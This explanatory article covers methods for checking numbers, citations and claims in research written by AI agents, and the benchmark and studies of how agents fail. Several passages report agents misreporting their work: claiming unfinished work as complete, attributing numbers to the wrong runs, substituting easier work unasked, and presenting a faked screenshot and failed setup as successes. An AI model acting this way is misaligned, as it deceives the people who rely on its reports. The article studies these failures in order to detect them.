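# Verifying numbers, claims and plans in AI-generated work

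## What an unverified claim is and what it means to check one

Verifying AI-generated work means comparing the statements in a document written by AI with evidence that could show them to be wrong. The documents are research papers, analyses, business reports and plans. Many of them now come from agents, which are AI models that work through many steps by themselves, running code, searching and writing files. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) calls a system an agent if it decides what to do next within at least one stage of the research, but not if a person directs every step.

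A claim is a statement in a document that could be true or false by itself: a number, a factual sentence, a citation or a step of a plan. It stays unverified until somebody compares it with evidence, though many unverified claims are true.

The short report below is invented, along with its figures and the study it cites. A company has asked an agent to train a model that sorts customers' messages into categories such as billing, delivery and returns. After some hours the agent hands in this summary:

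> The trained model put 91.4% of the 2,000 test messages into the right category, 3.2 percentage points more than the keyword baseline's 88.2%. A 2023 study by Okafor found that companies misfile long messages most often. Our model does better because it uses the whole message instead of single words. Training on twice as many messages should bring accuracy above 93%, and we propose this as the next experiment.

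Test messages are messages the agent kept out of training. The baseline is the simple method the new model has to beat, which here is a list of keywords for each category.

Besides the summary, the agent leaves a folder of the code, logs, data and result files it produced. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on open research problems, treats the paper, code and execution logs together as the agent's submission. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) accepts only machine-written result files as evidence for a number. It excludes the agent's code, notes and paper, because a figure in the agent's own prose is not evidence that an experiment produced it.

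The manager who asked for the work will probably never open the folder. That matters less with a human analyst, because the manager can ask where the 91.4% came from. Alfaqeeh and colleagues point out that agents' reports often go to people who never see the code or the logs, and who decide what to fund, adopt or publish from the numbers in the text. The volume of AI-generated work is also growing. In October 2026 OpenAI released 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts at once. About 42% of the main results came with a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, expect software to do most of the checking of such output, if it is checked at all. Ding and colleagues list problems that may keep a finished manuscript from being a discovery: a weak baseline, a run that nobody can reproduce, a citation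 to a paper that does not exist, or the best result picked out of many attempts.

### Kinds of claim and the evidence each one needs

*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) sorts the claims that current tools can check into four types (numerical, methodological, citation and conclusion) and states what evidence each type requires. The invented report contains claims of all four types and two sentences that don't fit the scheme well.

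The 91.4% is a numerical claim, and its evidence is in the work files. Meng and colleagues ask for a path from the reported value back to a recorded output, such as a line in a log. An auditor would look for an entry like 0.914, or 0.9138, which rounds to it, then check whether that entry belongs to this model, these messages and this measure. The same sentence also contains a methodological claim, that the agent tested the model on 2,000 messages it had kept out of training. The evidence for that is the code. Sentences often combine claims like this, so *FactReview* (2026), a system for reviewing papers, instructs its model to split any statement whose parts need different evidence and to keep the conditions that define the statement's scope.

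The auditor has to recalculate the comparison. A score of 91.4% on 2,000 messages means 1,828 correct ones, and 88.2% means 1,764. The gap is 64 messages, or 3.2 points, so the arithmetic is right. Meng and colleagues would call this comparison a conclusion claim, meaning that it has to follow from the claims beneath it by reasoning that others can check. Both methods must therefore also have been tested on the same 2,000 messages and scored by the same rule, and the auditor can't confirm that from the agent's sentence.

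To check the sentence about Okafor, the auditor must look for the study outside the folder and confirm that it exists and that its content matches the agent's description. Okafor might have found something different, such as that long messages take companies longest to answer. A log entry showing that the agent downloaded the paper would not establish what the paper contains or whether the agent described it correctly.

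The agent's claim that the model wins because it takes in the whole message is an interpretation, and the logs don't record reasons. Testing it requires a new experiment, such as shuffling the words in every test message and scoring both methods again. The keyword list's score doesn't depend on word order. If the model keeps its whole lead on shuffled messages, word order was not what helped it, and the agent's explanation is doubtful even though the 91.4% still holds. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, calls the general pattern "Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism", in which a result looks right but rests on incorrect reasoning and breaks when conditions change. The company would notice the problem when its customers switched from letters to five-word chat messages.

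The last sentence holds a prediction and a plan. Only running the experiment can show whether accuracy passes 93%. Until then, the statement should be treated as a hypothesis, a plan or future work, which is what *ResearchLoop* (2026), a protocol for AI-assisted research, prescribes for anything without matching evidence. But the plan depends on having another few thousand sorted messages and enough budget for the training, and somebody can check both today.

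Nothing in the report needs a proof. It would need one if the agent had written that no message can ever end up in two categories. Finding no clash in two thousand messages would not establish this, because "ever" includes messages that nobody has written yet. Eigner and colleagues reserve "proved" for a general proof or an exact certificate. They write "checked on examples" when a tool has tried particular cases, and "numerically supported" when the evidence comes from rounded computer arithmetic. They also point out that every tool checks only the object it receives, whether that is a formal statement, a script or a simulation. Whether that object expresses the same thing as the author's claim is a separate question, called fidelity.

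All of this applies to cautious statements too. If the agent had added that the gain "may partly reflect easier messages", it would have needed a basis for that as well. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a limitation found in the writer's material from a doubt that has no source there. Such a doubt only makes the sentence harder to fault, without telling the reader where the conclusion stops holding, as a limitation from the material does.

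### Traceable, true and sound

A claim is traceable if the work files contain its value for the same quantity that the sentence describes. A number that appears in the files but belongs to another experiment, metric or run is misattributed, so the claim is not traceable. Traceability shows where a number came from. It does not show that the claim is true, which depends on how the model actually performed, or that it is scientifically sound, which depends on whether the experiment could support the author's conclusion.

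Suppose the log of the right run records an accuracy of 0.914 for the right model and messages, so the agent's 91.4% is traceable. Suppose also that the scoring script wrongly counts a message as correct whenever the model returns no category, which happened for 200 of the 2,000 messages. The model then sorted only 1,628 correctly, or 81.4%. The fault doesn't affect the keyword list's 88.2%, because the list always returns a category, so the old method was better. The agent's number is traceable but false, and the experiment was unsound because it could not have compared the two methods fairly. An auditor who matches numbers against logs would pass the claim, and would be right about where the number came from.

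A claim can also be true without being sound. Even if the script were repaired and the model really scored 91.4%, all the test messages might date from the week before Christmas, when nearly everyone writes about deliveries. The agent's first sentence would then be traceable and true, but a poor guide to how the model will do in March.

A comparison may be invalid even when both numbers are correct. *From Output Quality to Auditability* (Qian and Ge, 2026) constructs a case in which an agent reports 58.1 on a mathematics test against a baseline of 52.3, a gain of 5.8. Both scores are in the files, but the baseline comes from an outdated version of the test questions, so the gain is meaningless. A reviewer who reruns the new method gets 58.1 again and is falsely reassured, whereas comparing the two configuration files reveals the mismatch without rerunning anything.

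A true claim can also be untraceable. For example, an agent may compute a value correctly while writing and never save it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore label a number "not found" when it is absent from the available files. They don't call it fabrication, which means reporting results that the described work did not produce.

Lee and colleagues make a similar separation in their grading. They check whether a submission is free of fabrication and unverifiable claims, and they use separate questions to judge whether it meets the bar that a scientist in the field has set, so an entirely honest paper can still fail the second condition.

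### Supported, contradicted, unverifiable

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a large collection of claims for testing fact-checking programs, labels each claim as supported, refuted, or not enough information. Most later schemes are variants of this one. A log entry of 0.914 for the right run supports the agent's accuracy figure, but only as evidence of where the figure came from. An entry of 0.874 for the same run and measure refutes it. If the agent deleted the log, the figure is unverifiable because there is not enough information.

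Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) argue in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* that this third verdict describes a claim and the evidence together, not the claim alone. If a technician restores the deleted log from a backup, the 91.4% figure may go from unverifiable to supported, even though the model's accuracy hasn't changed. A claim can be true or false while the available evidence is too thin to settle it, so "not verified" does not mean "false". To call a claim false, an auditor needs evidence against it.

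Fact-checking instructions differ on whether a lack of supporting evidence can refute a claim. *LLMpedia* (2026) instructs its AI fact-checker to choose "refuted" only when the evidence contains a positive statement that is incompatible with the claim, such as a founding date of 1920 where the claim has 1850. *AVeriTeC* (2023), a collection of real-world claims, instructs its human annotators to choose "not enough evidence" when in doubt, but allows "refuted" where evidence ought to exist and does not. One of its examples is a much-documented woman living in Spain who is alleged to be secretly Canadian.

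Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Absence Is Evidence* that a missing entry justifies a "no" when the record is complete and its scope covers the whole question. Suppose an auditor finds no trace of the keyword baseline ever having run. If the company's platform automatically logs every program the agent starts, and the log covers the whole job, the absence contradicts the agent's report. If the folder holds only what the agent chose to save, the baseline score is unverifiable. The score is also unverifiable if the platform's log is complete only for programs that ran on graphics processors, because a keyword list doesn't need one and could have run without being logged.

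Studies use verdict words such as "unverified" differently, so anyone comparing them should check the definitions. *AppliedScientist* (2026) has an AI model check reviews of papers for invented facts, and its instructions use "unverified" for a statement that the reviewed paper contradicts. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) checks a machine-written autobiography against the documented record of the life, and there an "unverified" scene may well have happened without leaving a record. Even the meaning of "supported" depends on the rules of the audit. Qian and Ge ask auditors to declare beforehand which property they are testing, which evidence they admit and how much remaining risk they tolerate. Two auditors can then disagree openly about those rules instead of each meaning something different by "verified".

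### Measuring a checker

The checker may be a person, a program that matches numbers against files, or an AI judge. An AI judge is a language model asked to grade or audit work, often against a list of yes-or-no criteria. Lee and colleagues give their judge the paper, the code and the logs, and it answers many small questions, such as whether the reported results can be traced to the logs. A fixed rule then turns the answers into a pass or a fail. All of these checkers make mistakes, and two quantities describe how often.

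Precision is the share of a checker's positive verdicts that are right. Recall is the share of the cases it should find that it does find. Take a longer report with 40 numerical claims, of which 30 are traceable and 10 are not, and a program that certifies those it can trace:

| | Certified | Not certified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceable | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Not traceable | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 40 |

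Its precision is 18/20, or 90%, and its recall is 18/30, or 60%. A reader can rely on most of its certificates, but it misses 12 traceable claims. Anyone who took "not certified" to mean "wrong" would wrongly reject 12 of the 20 uncertified claims. Neither figure is much use alone. A program that certified all 40 claims without checking them would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 75%, which is the share of claims in the report that are traceable.

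Precision and recall also depend on what counts as a positive verdict. Suppose the company uses the same program, with the same verdicts, to look for errors, and treats every uncertified number as an alarm. Of the 20 alarms, 8 are justified, so precision drops to 40%. The program catches 8 of the 10 bad numbers, so recall rises to 80%.

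## Why tested errors are corrected and untested ones stay

Suppose the agent in the customer-message example made two mistakes. In the code, it misspelled the name of the file that holds the test messages. In the write-up, it said Okafor's study found that companies misfile long messages most often, but the study found that companies take longest to answer them.

The agent fixes the misspelled file name in less than a minute. When it runs the script, the program can't find the file and stops with an error message that contains the wrong name and the line number. The agent reads this message before it chooses its next step. It can't work around the problem, because without the file it has no predictions and so no accuracy to report. If its repair is wrong, the next run stops too.

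The agent also receives signals after writing the wrong sentence. The computer confirms that it has saved the summary, and a spelling checker finds nothing to correct. If the summary belongs to a typeset paper, the typesetting program finishes without listing any errors. All of these signals would have been the same if the sentence had been right. To discover the mistake, the agent would have to reopen Okafor's study, and no later step of the job depends on its doing so.

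Code can hide errors in the same way. The faulty scoring script described earlier, which counted a message as correct whenever the model returned no category, runs without an error message and prints 91.4%. A program can also test prose, for example by comparing every number in the summary with the result files before the agent is allowed to submit it. Whether an error gets corrected depends on whether it changes the outcome of some step in the work and whether the agent sees that outcome.

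### A model of surviving errors

A small model shows how much this matters. Say that an error meets a check if the check's outcome could depend on it, and let k be the number of checks it meets. Each check detects the error with probability d, and a detected error leads to a fix with probability c. A single check then removes the error with probability dc, and the chance that the error survives all k checks is

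(1 − dc)^k

The wrong sentence about Okafor meets no checks (k = 0), so it survives with probability 1, however good the agent is at detecting and fixing errors. Another error might meet six checks, each with an even chance of detecting it (d = 0.5). If the agent fixes nine out of ten errors it detects (c = 0.9), that error survives with probability 0.55^6, or about 3%. If the agent fixes only one in five (c = 0.2), the probability is 0.9^6, or about 53%.

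Suppose the agent makes 100 errors. Fifty of them each go through six checks of the first kind, and the other fifty go through none. One or two of the first fifty remain at the end, along with all of the second fifty. Almost every error in the finished document is therefore in a place that no test reached, even though the agent was equally careless everywhere.

The formula assumes that the checks are independent, and often they aren't. Suppose all six checks miss the same half of the errors and detect the other half. The average detection rate is still 0.5, but with c = 0.9 about 50% of the errors survive instead of 3%. Something like this happened in a run that Lee and colleagues published, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 simulated a quantum system. The agent had tested whether the answer settled down as the steps got finer and whether energy stayed constant. Later it noticed that these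 tests were "both blind to a constant coefficient error". A simulation with a wrong constant can pass both tests because it accurately simulates a different system.

### Nine agents on fifteen open problems

The most detailed evidence about which errors survive comes from a benchmark that Lee and colleagues released in October 2026. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, helped set 15 research problems. Each problem starts from an existing paper and asks for a follow-up study that, as far as the scientists knew, nobody had published. The fields include quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and all the experiments run on a computer. Nine agents each attempted every problem, producing 135 submissions.

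The agents had the original paper with its code and data, internet access, and no time limit. For six of the problems, they had a machine with eight high-end graphics processors. They knew the rules in advance, including that every number in the paper must trace to a log entry. When an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it and had it assess its own work, for up to five rounds or until it judged its submission complete.

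None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. Only three agents passed that check on any problem: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 11 of 15, its GPT-5.6 Sol on 6, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The remaining six agents, three older Claude models and three Chinese open-weight models, failed it every time. The faults fall into seven categories, and a submission can appear in more than one:

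| Integrity failure | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Paper and code do not match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| False claim of completed work | 68 |
| Held-out test data used in development | 23 |
| Misleading comparison or conclusion | 21 |
| Misreported baseline result | 15 |
| Hard-coded result presented as computed | 2 |

Agents rarely type a result into the code and present it as computed. The common failures are disagreements between the paper and its accompanying files. Running the code never reveals these because the program doesn't read the paper.

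The integrity check is strict, because one failed question fails the whole submission. Lowering the pass mark to 90% of the questions only raises the number of passing submissions from 21 to 31, all from the same three agents. Lee and colleagues call the failing submissions "not honest", but the categories don't establish dishonesty, since carelessness can also cause a mismatch between a paper and its code. GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the agent with the best score, which is a reason for caution about its lead.

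Even fewer submissions met the other two conditions. Only one contained everything the task required, and 128 had inadequate files or records, such as a dated plan written before the evaluation or a training log for each run. No submission met the standard the scientist had set.

Lee and colleagues report results for 135 submissions, a count that Alfaqeeh and colleagues confirm in their own analysis of the same material. To study how the agents worked in more detail, Lee and colleagues sampled 64 runs from a pool of 105, the number that seven agents produce on 15 problems. They describe the sample as spanning all nine agents, but the list of runs includes only seven, omitting GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The findings from the 64 runs therefore cover only the weaker agents and GPT-5.6 Sol.

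An AI model first searched these 64 runs for three behaviours that the researchers had chosen beforehand. Three of the researchers then reviewed every label by hand and settled disagreements by discussion. They found lenient self-verification in 58 runs, where the agent took a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. All six runs without it came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also the only one of the seven agents that ever passed the integrity check. One such agent is too few to establish a cause, but this is what one would expect if strict self-checking keeps false claims out of papers.

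In one of the 58 runs, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two values of a setting, 6 and 7, but its launch script included them only at 7. The agent then wrote a program to check that all experiments had finished, and gave it the launch script's list instead of the original plan. The program reported "41/41" runs complete with no outputs missing. The four planned runs at 6 had never started, and the agent relied on the checker again in its later reviews. The checker could have found a listed run that crashed, but its result could not depend on a run absent from the list, so in terms of the model, the missing runs had k = 0.

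Claude Opus 4.8 made a similar mistake in the quantum project. The task called for results on four test systems with each of two hardware layouts, eight combinations in all. The agent checked only the four combinations with the second layout but recorded a pass for all eight.

Another run by the same model shows which errors an agent's own checks tend to catch. The agent was writing a paper on predicting the energies of molecules, and it declared a table of input features complete. Over the next few hundred steps, it searched the paper for typesetting errors, leftover placeholders and broken references, found none, and reported that every check had passed. More than 500 steps after declaring the table complete, it read the finished paper from beginning to end and found several substantive errors, including that the table listed 17 features while the text gave 27. None of the automatic searches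 could replace that reading.

When Lee and colleagues compared runs by the same agent on different problems, the longer runs passed no larger share of the criteria than the shorter ones. The model predicts this result if the additional hours go into checks that don't test for the remaining errors.

The benchmark records only the errors left at the end, not the bugs that agents fixed along the way, so it can't show how much more often tested errors are corrected than untested ones.

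### Why agents leave claims untested

An agent could in principle write a test for each of its sentences. One explanation for why it doesn't is how it was trained. Developers improve agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can run the code from a programming exercise, but it has to judge a research report at least partly by how it reads. An agent that skips a difficult step in a report without mentioning it may therefore score as well as one that does the work.

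Ryan Greenblatt set out this explanation in April 2026 in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research. Greenblatt calls the resulting tendency apparent-success-seeking, meaning that the agent tries to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of other aims. In Greenblatt's experience, agents oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished, mostly on large or difficult tasks and on work that a program can't easily check. They typically skip the harder parts, where they would have been likely to fail.

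The essay's evidence comes mainly from one person's use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. That use was unusual because the agents worked alone for long periods, near the limit of what they could do. Greenblatt notes that ordinary supervised programming probably produces fewer of these problems. Both models are now several versions old, but Lee and colleagues benchmarked newer models and found the same pattern of unfinished work presented as finished.

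OpenAI has published a measurement that fits the training explanation. Its researchers compared early and late versions of a model from reinforcement learning, in situations where two parties had different preferences. The model's lean towards the grader's preference tended to grow during training when one party was the grader, but the gap stayed small when neither was. In another test, where honesty conflicted with completing a task, the model's honesty depended on what it predicted the grader would reward.

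Scoring rules can encourage false statements even when the grader knows the right answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right then scores 0.2 points on average by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know", so it should always guess. The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Guessing with probability p of being right then scores p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) on average, which is positive only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, and the model with the 20% chance loses 2.2 points on average by guessing.

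This explains invented dates and citations well, but it is a weaker explanation for an agent that reports experiments it never ran, because the agent could check its own files and isn't uncertain about a fact in the same sense. The penalty also works only where the grader recognises a wrong answer, so it does little to correct claims that nobody tests.

Agents might still catch such errors by rereading their work, though this used to help little. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review their own answers to reasoning problems without outside information. The answers did not improve overall and sometimes got worse. In earlier reports of success, researchers had often used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, but a model doesn't have those answers in real work.

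Those models are long out of date, and results from 2026 are more mixed. The agent with the incomplete table did find its mistake by rereading. Redwood Research's essay describes an agent that built test questions that contained part of their own answers. When asked to show some of the data, the agent presented a tidy sample without mentioning the fault, but it identified the fault at once when asked whether it noticed any issues. Current models can therefore detect many of their own errors, but whether they do depends heavily on being asked. Greenblatt got further with checklists and separate AI reviewers, though write-ups sometimes misled the reviewers too. Greenblatt estimates that measures designed for one particular case solved about 80% of one aspect of the problem and about 50% of another.

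An error that survives the step in which it arose can also become harder to find, because later steps start from the write-up. *Science at LLM Speed* (Meiklejohn, 2026) gives an example from a project with a research agent that worked largely unsupervised. Meiklejohn, a software researcher, asked the agent to study improvisation in recordings of live concerts by the band Goose. The agent produced a detector for passages in which the band departs from the written song, and Meiklejohn described it on a web page and showed it to two friends. An audit then tested the detector on 44 recordings that had not been used to develop it. The detector failed because it mistook changes within the written songs for improvisation, and Meiklejohn took the page down.

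For the second attempt, Meiklejohn wrote a new method that warned against dividing the music at fixed ninety-second boundaries. The agent's first program used those boundaries anyway, and the agent never reported the contradiction. Relying on the agent's reports, Meiklejohn put two draft articles online and sent friends listening assignments, but later had to withdraw the drafts and abandon the listening study. The detector had gone through a test it could fail, but no step compared the code with the declared method, so the boundary error affected everything built on it.

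### Inability or incentive

These causes suggest either that agents are not yet good enough to notice when a claim lacks support, or that training has taught them that noticing brings no reward. In the model, inability mainly lowers d. A bad incentive lowers c, because the agent doesn't correct errors it has detected, and it can also lower k, because the agent decides which checks to run. Redwood Research reports that agents seem reluctant to test a finished program as a whole and prefer narrow tests they can be confident of passing.

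Some failures look like inability. In a mathematical project from the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 found that several methods produced nearly identical numbers and treated this as support for the claim that the methods were equivalent. Showing equivalence would have required a derivation. Lee and colleagues point out that the same agent fixed other problems it had diagnosed. The error looks like a misunderstanding of what the evidence could establish, and a human student might well make the same mistake.

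The case for incentives as the explanation rests on agents that evidently had the information. Greenblatt found that an agent which had just claimed to be finished would usually admit, when asked directly, that it hadn't carried out all the instructions, so it was able to detect the gap. OpenAI's finding that honesty varied with the grader's supposed preference is hard to explain by inability for the same reason.

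Experiments with DeepSeek V4 Pro support both diagnoses. The agent had to make a program draw a chart in under 150 milliseconds without changing the picture, but the automatic test for both conditions was not working. In one run, the agent met the time limit by changing the picture and submitted the program as a success. The experimenters then replayed the run from just before that decision. The false submissions stopped when they added a notice that the test was working again, while a notice that it was still broken had little effect. In another run, the time measurements were unreliable, and the agent concluded that its program would be fast enough on a less busy computer. The notice that the test was working made no difference in this case, because the agent was willing to let the test decide. The first run looks like a response to weak oversight, while the second looks more like poor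 judgement that happened to favour the agent.

Greenblatt doubts that agents pursue a coherent plan to deceive, and suspects instead a collection of habits that did well in training, combined with motivated reasoning. That seems the most plausible reading of the evidence so far. If so, greater ability may not solve the problem, because a more capable agent can get better at writing convincing reports as well as at doing the work. The benchmark gives some hope, though, since Claude Opus 5.5 passed 90% of the individual integrity questions and Claude Opus 4.8 passed only 65%. The diagnosis matters less for untested claims, because an error with k = 0 survives whether the agent is unable to find it or has no reason to look.

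### Errors that agents detect and leave in place

Missing signals explain only part of why errors stay, because agents also leave some errors they know about. In 34 of the 64 runs that Lee and colleagues examined, the agent recognised that it had not met a requirement, then documented the shortfall or carried on with an inferior solution. Detection had succeeded in these runs, so the low value was c. In 21 runs, the agent replaced required work with something smaller or easier without permission.

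GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, developed a method for calculating the forces between atoms. The method beat the baseline when the agent held back a fifth of the data, but lost to it when fitted to all the data. After working hard to improve the method, the agent acknowledged that it also missed its target for learning from few examples and did worse on all three additional metals. The agent then wrote the paper around these results and checked that its records were complete.

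Readers are much better off with a paper that reports a missed target than with one that hides the shortfall. For someone checking the claims, reporting the missed target counts as a correction, even though the research itself failed. So the 34 runs are evidence against the idea that agents repair everything they detect, but they don't show that 34 papers contained false statements about the shortfall.

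In a plasma physics project, Claude Opus 4.8 declared beforehand how closely its reduced simulations should match the published ones. Two of the four comparisons exceeded the deviation limit of 0.30, the worse one reaching 0.81. The agent reported the failure in the paper. It also argued that the declared test was the wrong one and proposed a comparison with its own simplified model instead. The numbers in that passage may all be correct, but the agent chose the replacement test after seeing the original one fail.

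Detected errors can also go unreported. Greenblatt had an agent set up some new computers with an existing script. The script failed and printed errors, but the agent reported that the job was done. When Greenblatt later found that the machines didn't work and asked the agent about it, the agent knew about the failure. Greenblatt also tried to stop agents from quitting early by requiring them to output a sentence confirming that they had worked through a checklist. Some agents wrote the sentence without working through the checklist. If an agent can satisfy a check by writing a sentence, it can finish without completing the work.

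In another experiment, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to add a dark colour scheme to a web application and take a screenshot for the user to review. The screenshot tool couldn't run because it needed a browser that was missing, and the agent had no internet access to install one. In 22 of 175 runs, the agent made a substitute picture and didn't tell the user that it wasn't a real screenshot. In one of these runs, it had noted in its reasoning that the tool didn't work, yet its report described the picture as the tool's output. The missing browser was about as clear a signal as the misspelled file name in the earlier example, which that agent fixed within a minute and had to fix before it could report any accuracy. DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't repair its tool, but it could have reported the problem, and nothing in the task stopped it from handing in the substitute instead.

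## Tracing a reported number to the run that produced it

An auditor can find some wrong numbers without opening the agent's folder, because the numbers in a document must be consistent with each other. Psychologists developed two consistency checks for human-written papers, and an auditor can use both on an agent's text.

### Checks that need only the document

The program statcheck recalculates the p-values in an article from the test statistics and degrees of freedom printed next to them. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect, and psychologists usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The program converts the article to plain text, finds results in the American Psychological Association's format, and flags any p-value that doesn't match the recalculated one. If the two values fall on opposite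 sides of 0.05, it flags a gross inconsistency.

The comparison has to allow for rounding. Suppose a paper reports "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05". A t of exactly 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom gives p = 0.055, which is above the reported threshold. But the reported 2.0 could be rounded from any t between 1.95 and 2.05, so p could be anywhere from 0.0498 to 0.0613. Statcheck accepts the result because part of that range is below 0.05.

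In *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) ran the program statcheck on 30,717 articles and extracted about 258,000 results. Half of the articles with such results contained at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight contained a gross inconsistency. In 49 articles that other researchers had already checked by hand, the program found only 67.5% of the results, mostly because it can't read tables or results with an effect size printed in the middle. It also raises false alarms. Nuijten and Polanin (2020) explain in *statcheck* that researchers who run many tests often multiply their p-values to compensate, and the multiplied value no longer fits the test statistic.

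Journals can run the program before they publish. *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline* compares more than 7,000 articles from two journals that did so and two similar journals that didn't, and links the practice to a steep drop in inconsistencies. The journals chose whether to adopt it, so other changes at those journals may explain part of the drop.

The GRIM test checks whether a reported mean is possible for its sample size. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) introduces it with an invented study in which 28 people answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, and the reported mean is 5.19. The answers must add up to a whole number. Multiplying 5.19 by 28 gives 145.32, so the closest possible totals are 145 and 146. But 145/28 rounds to 5.18 and 146/28 rounds to 5.21, so no set of 28 answers has a mean that rounds to 5.19.

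With 28 answers, only 28 of the 100 possible two-digit endings can occur, so a random error in the decimals has a 72% chance of producing an impossible mean. That chance shrinks as the sample grows, and with 100 or more answers every two-decimal mean is possible. Brown and Heathers found means they could test in 71 of 260 psychology articles, and 36 of those 71 contained at least one impossible mean. They asked for the data behind 21 articles, received nine datasets, and confirmed a reporting error in all nine.

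A failed test doesn't show which number is wrong. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) stresses that the test requires whole-number observations and a known sample size. If one of the 28 people had skipped the question, the sample size would be wrong but the mean could still be right, because the remaining 27 answers could add up to 140, and 140/27 rounds to 5.19.

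GRIM doesn't help with the customer-message report because one message in 2,000 is 0.05%, so every percentage with one decimal place is possible, including 91.4%. Arithmetic also couldn't reveal that an agent had reported the right score for the wrong method. An auditor needs the work files to find out which run produced a number.

### From the sentence to the result file

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that looks for the source of each reported number. It uses no AI model, so it gives the same verdict every time, and anyone can see how it reached that verdict. They tried it on the submissions to the benchmark of fifteen open research problems.

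The program begins with the source text of the agent's paper and extracts every number with a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent. It ignores whole numbers, which are mostly counts and years, and the evaluation also leaves out numbers with a single significant digit, because they match too many things. With each number, the program keeps the words around it, taken from the surrounding 160 characters if the number is in a sentence, or from the row label, column header and caption if it is in a table.

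The program then indexes the numbers in the machine-written result files, again with their associated words. In a log, these are the words on the same line, and in a structured data file, they are the labels leading to the value. Words in the file's path are included too. The program sets aside bulk data, such as lists of more than 20 values, because a paper's summary figure rarely comes from a raw dump.

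Next it matches values. A reported value v with d decimal places matches a recorded value u if u rounds to v:

|u − v| ≤ ½ × 10^(−d)

For a percentage, the program also tries 100 × u, so a recorded 0.9138 matches a reported 91.4%.

Several entries may match, and the program scores each one by the words it shares with the claim. If C is the set of content words around the claim and E is the set of words attached to the entry, then

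score = (words in both C and E) / (√(words in C or E) × √(words in C))

Suppose the words around the 91.4% are reduced to six: trained, model, test, messages, right, category. The correct log entry has five: trained, model, test, messages, accuracy. They share four words and contain seven distinct words in total, so the score is 4/(√7 × √6), or about 0.62. Dividing by the square root of the number of distinct words lowers the score of long, generic entries that share words with many claims. The claim gets the score of its highest-scoring entry.

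A high score can still be a coincidence, especially in a file full of similar numbers with similar labels. The program therefore repeats the search with up to ten decoys, which are false values close to the real one:

decoy = v + k × 10^(−d), for k = ±2, ±4, ±6, ±8, ±10

For 91.4% the decoys are 91.2, 91.6, 91.0 and so on, out to 90.4 and 92.4. Each keeps the words of the original claim. The program then calculates

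p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high as the real value) / (1 + number of decoys)

It certifies the claim if the score is at least 0.12 and p is at most 0.1. With ten decoys, the real value has to beat every one, because a tie with a single decoy raises p from 1/11 (about 0.09) to 2/11 (about 0.18). If nothing outside the bulk data matches, the verdict is "untraced". If something matches but the claim misses either threshold, the verdict is "unattributed".

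Alfaqeeh and colleagues work through two claims from the benchmark. One paper reports that an entropy rises to 0.8749 bits. Two entries match, and the better one is 0.87487, labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits". It scores 0.38, higher than any decoy, and the program certifies the claim. Another paper reports a result of 0.1000 for one of its models. This value appears 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match is a setting in a training configuration that scores only 0.11, and the program leaves the claim unattributed. People who labelled the two claims without seeing these verdicts judged the 0.8749 traceable and the 0.1000 misattributed.

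The threshold of 0.12 is low enough to let some misattributed numbers through. For example, the agent might report the keyword baseline's 88.2% as the trained model's score. The baseline's log entry might contain the words "keyword", "baseline", "test", "messages" and "accuracy". Only "test" and "messages" also appear in the claim, but the match score is about 0.27, still above the threshold. If no recorded value lies near any of the decoys, the program certifies the wrong number.

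### Misattributed or invented

Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand to find out how often agents report numbers without support and how well the program detects them. They fixed the program's thresholds before labelling. They saw each number in context with the three best-matching entries and could open other files, but couldn't see the program's verdict. Forty-five of the numbers were settings or extraction errors. They judged 158 of the remaining 211 traceable and 53 unsupported.

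Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were misattributed and 6 were not found in the files. After correcting for how they drew the sample, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are misattributed. One agent reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its own method, but the value came from a run of the baseline. Other agents reported a standard deviation as a mean, or the result of one run as the average of several. Some of the six missing numbers were quoted from earlier literature, and others were probably values an agent calculated while writing and never saved.

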